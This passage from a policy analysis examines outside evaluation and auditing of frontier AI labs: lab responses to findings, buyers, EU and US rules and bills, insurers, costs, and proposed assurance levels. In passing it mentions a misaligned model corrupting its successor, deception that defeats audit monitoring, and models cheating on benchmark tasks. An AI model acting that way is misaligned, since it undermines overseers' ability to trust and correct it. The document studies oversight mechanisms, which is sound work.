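The study counts a finding as having no response even if the lab fixed the weakness quietly or announced the fix without naming the outsider who found it, so the 86% is not the share of problems that labs ignored. If labs had quietly fixed the problems in half of those 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, and the study would still report 86%. Labs had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. And the sample contains only published reports, so it misses problems that assessors raised privately and labs fixed before release.

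A lab that had fixed a serious problem would have good reason to say so, and the public can't check a fix it can't see. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal duties to respond, repair and follow up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Few customers choose a model by how its developer responded to METR, but a disappointing benchmark score gets attention even without a formal duty. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC Prize's games, for instance, presumably because customers compare models on such scores.

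## Who will buy outside evaluation, and on what terms?

Labs already spend heavily on tests that help them improve their models, and other companies spend less on help choosing a model. Safety audits have no such natural customer. Demand for them comes mostly from governments, and no US law yet requires a lab to hire an auditor.

### Labs

Labs are probably the largest buyers, though Arena and other sellers don't publish how much of their income comes from labs. Before a launch, a lab wants a score that customers will believe, so it is paying mostly for the evaluator's independence. During training, it wants hard, fresh tasks and a detailed account of where its model fails. Independence hardly matters at that stage, and the lab has no reason to publish anything.

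Spending on training tests has more room to grow than spending on launch scores. Evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI score any important model once it goes on sale, whether or not the lab pays, so a lab that buys a launch score is mostly paying to get the result sooner. Labs might pay more for launch scores if large customers stopped accepting self-reported ones. Demand for training tests could fall if models learn to write and check good tasks themselves. Cognition already has its agent search FrontierCode tasks for ways to cheat.

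### Companies choosing a model

Little evidence shows whether independent scores change what companies buy. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and reported that companies used outside rankings, including Arena's, as a first filter before testing models on their own data. The firm has invested in Arena and Vals AI, so it gains if people believe this finding.

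In *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, Wang (2026) calls in-house evaluation "the new competitive differentiator". There is a good case for that view, because a company can test models on tasks that match its work, with the harness and settings it will use. Cursor, Zapier and Cognition, whose products depend on other companies' models, all wrote their own tests. SWE-2's uneven results across coding benchmarks also show that a public score can be a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

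In-house testing takes a lot of staff time, though. Suppose a company wants to try ten models on 200 of its customers' emails, and an employee needs ten minutes to judge each answer. Judging all 2,000 would take about 333 hours. If outside scores let the company drop seven models at the start, the work would fall to 100 hours. At $50 an hour, the 233 hours saved are worth about $11,700, more than twice the yearly price of an Artificial Analysis Pro seat.

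A shortlist based on outside scores could leave out the model that handles a company's emails best, so outside scores and private tests work better together. A buyer who uses scores only to make a shortlist has little reason to pay for great precision, and the firm's free charts might be enough. This limits what companies will pay, but that could change if big customers wrote outside testing into their contracts.

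### What the law already requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to do so.

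Under the code, developers evaluate a model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

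California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new frontier model, but it doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, takes a similar disclosure-based approach.

All of these rules concern severe risks. A lab can still run every coding benchmark in its launch table itself.

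### Promises and bills

The most immediate demand for auditors in the US comes from a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed with the White House in September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three tasks that each company agreed in December to complete by the 31st: form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

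"Hiring" evaluators may not mean paying them, either. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord. Two of the four assessors, METR and Transluce, say they take no payment for such work. Six new clients could therefore bring evaluators a lot of work without a matching increase in income.

Three bills in Congress would go further.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role for outsiders |
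|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | Evaluate models for systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers disclose their part in assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar approach, based on disclosure |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Each company hires an auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent organisations verify developers' safety work |
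| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organisations verify; government approves each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test models inside the companies |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill split outside scrutiny into two jobs, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explains. A licensed "independent verification organisation" would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough, and an auditor would check whether the developer followed it. If a developer promised in its framework to test every model for hacking skills before release, the verification organisation would judge whether those tests were sufficient, and the auditor would check whether the developer ran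 them.

According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, audits would be annual and the rules would apply from $50 million in revenue, with stricter ones above $5 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough verifiers; few other proposals plan for a shortage.

The July bill would also have overridden state safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to that override in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

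The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would send work to private organisations, while under the SAFE bill government staff would do the testing, and the government might hire some experts away from evaluation companies. SAFE would also be slow to create any demand, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The main dispute is over whether audits should be mandatory. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for mandatory, independent audits. The companies have reason to resist. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft that preceded FRONTIER.

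California may act sooner. Its lawmakers want to put independent safety auditors inside the leading labs, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), published on 8 December. But a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, Newsweek reports in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

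### Insurers and investors

An insurer that covers damage caused by AI has a direct interest in an honest audit, but many insurers are still deciding whether to offer that cover. Brundage and colleagues note that some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. The researchers want governments to decide on these requests quickly and to require labs that sell to the state to hold explicit cover for AI risks. A lab would then need insurance to win a government contract, and the insurer could demand an audit before setting a price.

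Insurers could justify the cost of an audit only for large policies. If an insurer expects to pay out $1 million a year on a policy, a $450,000 audit would cost nearly half that much. Several insurers could share one audit, or the lab could pay for an audit that all of them accept, though the lab would then be choosing its own examiner again.

Investors have so far put much more money into evaluation companies than into evaluating the labs they own. An investor buying a large stake in a lab could ask for an audit first. Companies planning a merger already allow similar inspections by giving confidential material to a "clean team" that stays out of commercial decisions.

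### How large is the market?

Most published market estimates cover AI assurance, a much wider business than scoring frontier models. The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, adding about £1 billion a year to the economy. Its definition included tools and services for checking any AI system, such as a bank's lending software, and only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance.

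Frontier auditing could be a small business even if it matters a great deal to the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a limited audit of one system might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a broader one $1 million or more, though they call these figures very uncertain. As a rough estimate, the six companies in the White House accord would together spend at least $13 million to $20 million a year if each bought one broad audit and four limited ones. Arena alone has annualised revenue of $100 million.

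### Letting outsiders run the whole launch table

Under a proposal from May 2026, an outside organisation, rather than the lab, would use a standard method to measure every benchmark score that the lab reports at launch. There could be one such organisation or, preferably, several, each specialising in a field such as coding, cybersecurity or biology.

The lab would provide a checkpoint through an API at least a week before release and list the tests it wanted. The evaluator would commit in advance to publishing the results at launch. If the lab wanted its own harness used, the evaluator would run the tests with both that harness and a standard one, and report both scores. Labs could also give the evaluator their internal tests to run on rivals' models without publishing the questions.

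The two-harness rule is the best part of the plan. With it, OpenAI's launch table would have shown Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 beside its 99.9%, and readers could have compared the lower figure with rivals' scores from the same harness. The commitment to publish would stop a lab from hiding an outside result it disliked. But the lab would still choose the tests, probably after running them all in-house, so it could leave out those it expected to do badly on. The evaluator could prevent this by requiring every lab to take a core set of tests.

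A large lab could easily afford the plan's computing costs, though a small developer might need a subsidy. If each of the 40 rows in OpenAI's table cost as much to run as the $5,800 Terminal-Bench test, the total would be $232,000 with one harness and $464,000 with two. Most of the tests cost less than that one.

Finishing in a week would be harder. On FrontierCode, a model with five effort settings needs about 2,500 attempts, so two harnesses would need 5,000, or about 30 an hour, day and night. Enough machines could handle that if the lab allowed heavy use, but people would still have to check for cheating. If software flagged 5% of the transcripts and each took 20 minutes to read, the checks for this one benchmark would take 83 hours, or about a working week for two people.

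Labs often adjust a model until the last hours before launch, so they would have to freeze it a week earlier or accept scores for a slightly different one. The proposal calls for a checkpoint "extremely similar" to the released model and acknowledges that this is hard to verify. To check, an evaluator could rerun a sample of the tests on the public version after launch.

A week before release is also too late for some safety work. Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model might corrupt its successor while the lab is still using it internally. This is a good reason not to treat outside capability scores as a safety check, though it isn't a strong objection to the scores themselves.

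Under the proposal, the evaluators would be non-profits funded by labs, governments and donors. No single funder would be essential, and labs would have no seats on the board. The funding rule would protect an evaluator better against pressure from one lab than against pressure from all of them. If five labs each gave 12% of the budget, for example, any one could withdraw without closing the evaluator, but together they would supply 60%, and they might all prefer easier tests.

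The plan has no way to force labs to join. Its supporters hope that one lab's participation will embarrass the rest into joining, or that governments and large companies will require outside testing in big contracts. The second is more realistic, since labs can already leave a major outside index out of a launch post with few consequences. Until then, labs could agree on how to run public benchmarks and publish a joint report on current and older models. That would make their scores easier to compare, though the labs would still be scoring themselves.

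### Auditing the company

The January 2026 proposal from Brundage and colleagues addresses a different problem, safety and security. Auditors would examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. An auditor might approve the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company might also give the approved model a new tool the next week, or protect its model weights poorly even though its public service is secure.

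The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals, safety records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
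| 3, high | Several years | Full access and authority to examine anything | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections and checks on the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1 the auditor largely believes what the company tells it. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. At level 3 the auditor can account for the company's computing power well enough to detect a large undisclosed training run. Level 4 is meant to give the confidence that countries would need to rely on a treaty.

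Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. The access given to METR's six staff at Anthropic resembles level 2 in several ways, which suggests the level 2 forecast was only slightly optimistic.

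The terms get stricter at each level. A level 1 auditor would disclose its conflicts of interest. At level 2 it would also need income from several sources, and staff would have to wait before moving between labs and auditors. At level 3 the company under audit couldn't pay the auditor. That follows the lesson from Gujarat, but the proposal doesn't settle who would pay instead.

Audits also go out of date. Anthropic launched three versions of Fable between June and November, replacing each of the first two in less than three months. A three-month audit of either, begun on launch day, would have ended after the model had been replaced. Brundage and colleagues would therefore review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release separately, and use software to monitor for changes in between. A finding would lapse automatically when the facts behind it changed. This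 is sensible, but it would require auditors to work continuously rather than occasionally.

### Who could do the work?

Both plans need experienced evaluators, and there aren't many. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six inside OpenAI. If each of the six companies in the accord took a team that size all year round, they would need 36 evaluators, not counting those needed to run launch tables or work for regulators.

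Writing new tests also requires experts. Maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours on the first version of FrontierCode, which would cost at least $600,000 at $100 an hour. Running it on 50 models at $5,800 each would cost $290,000. Cognition replaced the benchmark with a harder version within five months, so an outside evaluator would have to budget more for writing tests than for computing.

These costs favour large organisations, which can spread the cost of a new benchmark over many customers. A few firms might come to dominate, as they do in credit rating, and a regulator would then hesitate to suspend one. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers licensed verifiers that compete and can lose their licences for poor work. Competition would give verifiers a reason to improve their methods, but labs that choose their own verifier could pick the most lenient. Having only one evaluator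 per field would prevent this, but would leave nobody to expose its mistakes. Randomly assigning labs to licensed evaluators would avoid both problems, provided there were several good ones.

There may be fewer separate evaluators than there are organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members for their overlapping staff and their reliance on donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The January auditing paper lists Dattani under a third organisation, the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance.

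Links like these don't show that any finding was wrong. Donors who worry about AI risk are unlikely to want lenient reports, so any bias from their money would differ from the bias created by a lab's. The overlap matters more when a second evaluator is supposed to check the first. Level 4 calls for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies", and teams with the same donors and advisers would struggle to meet that condition.
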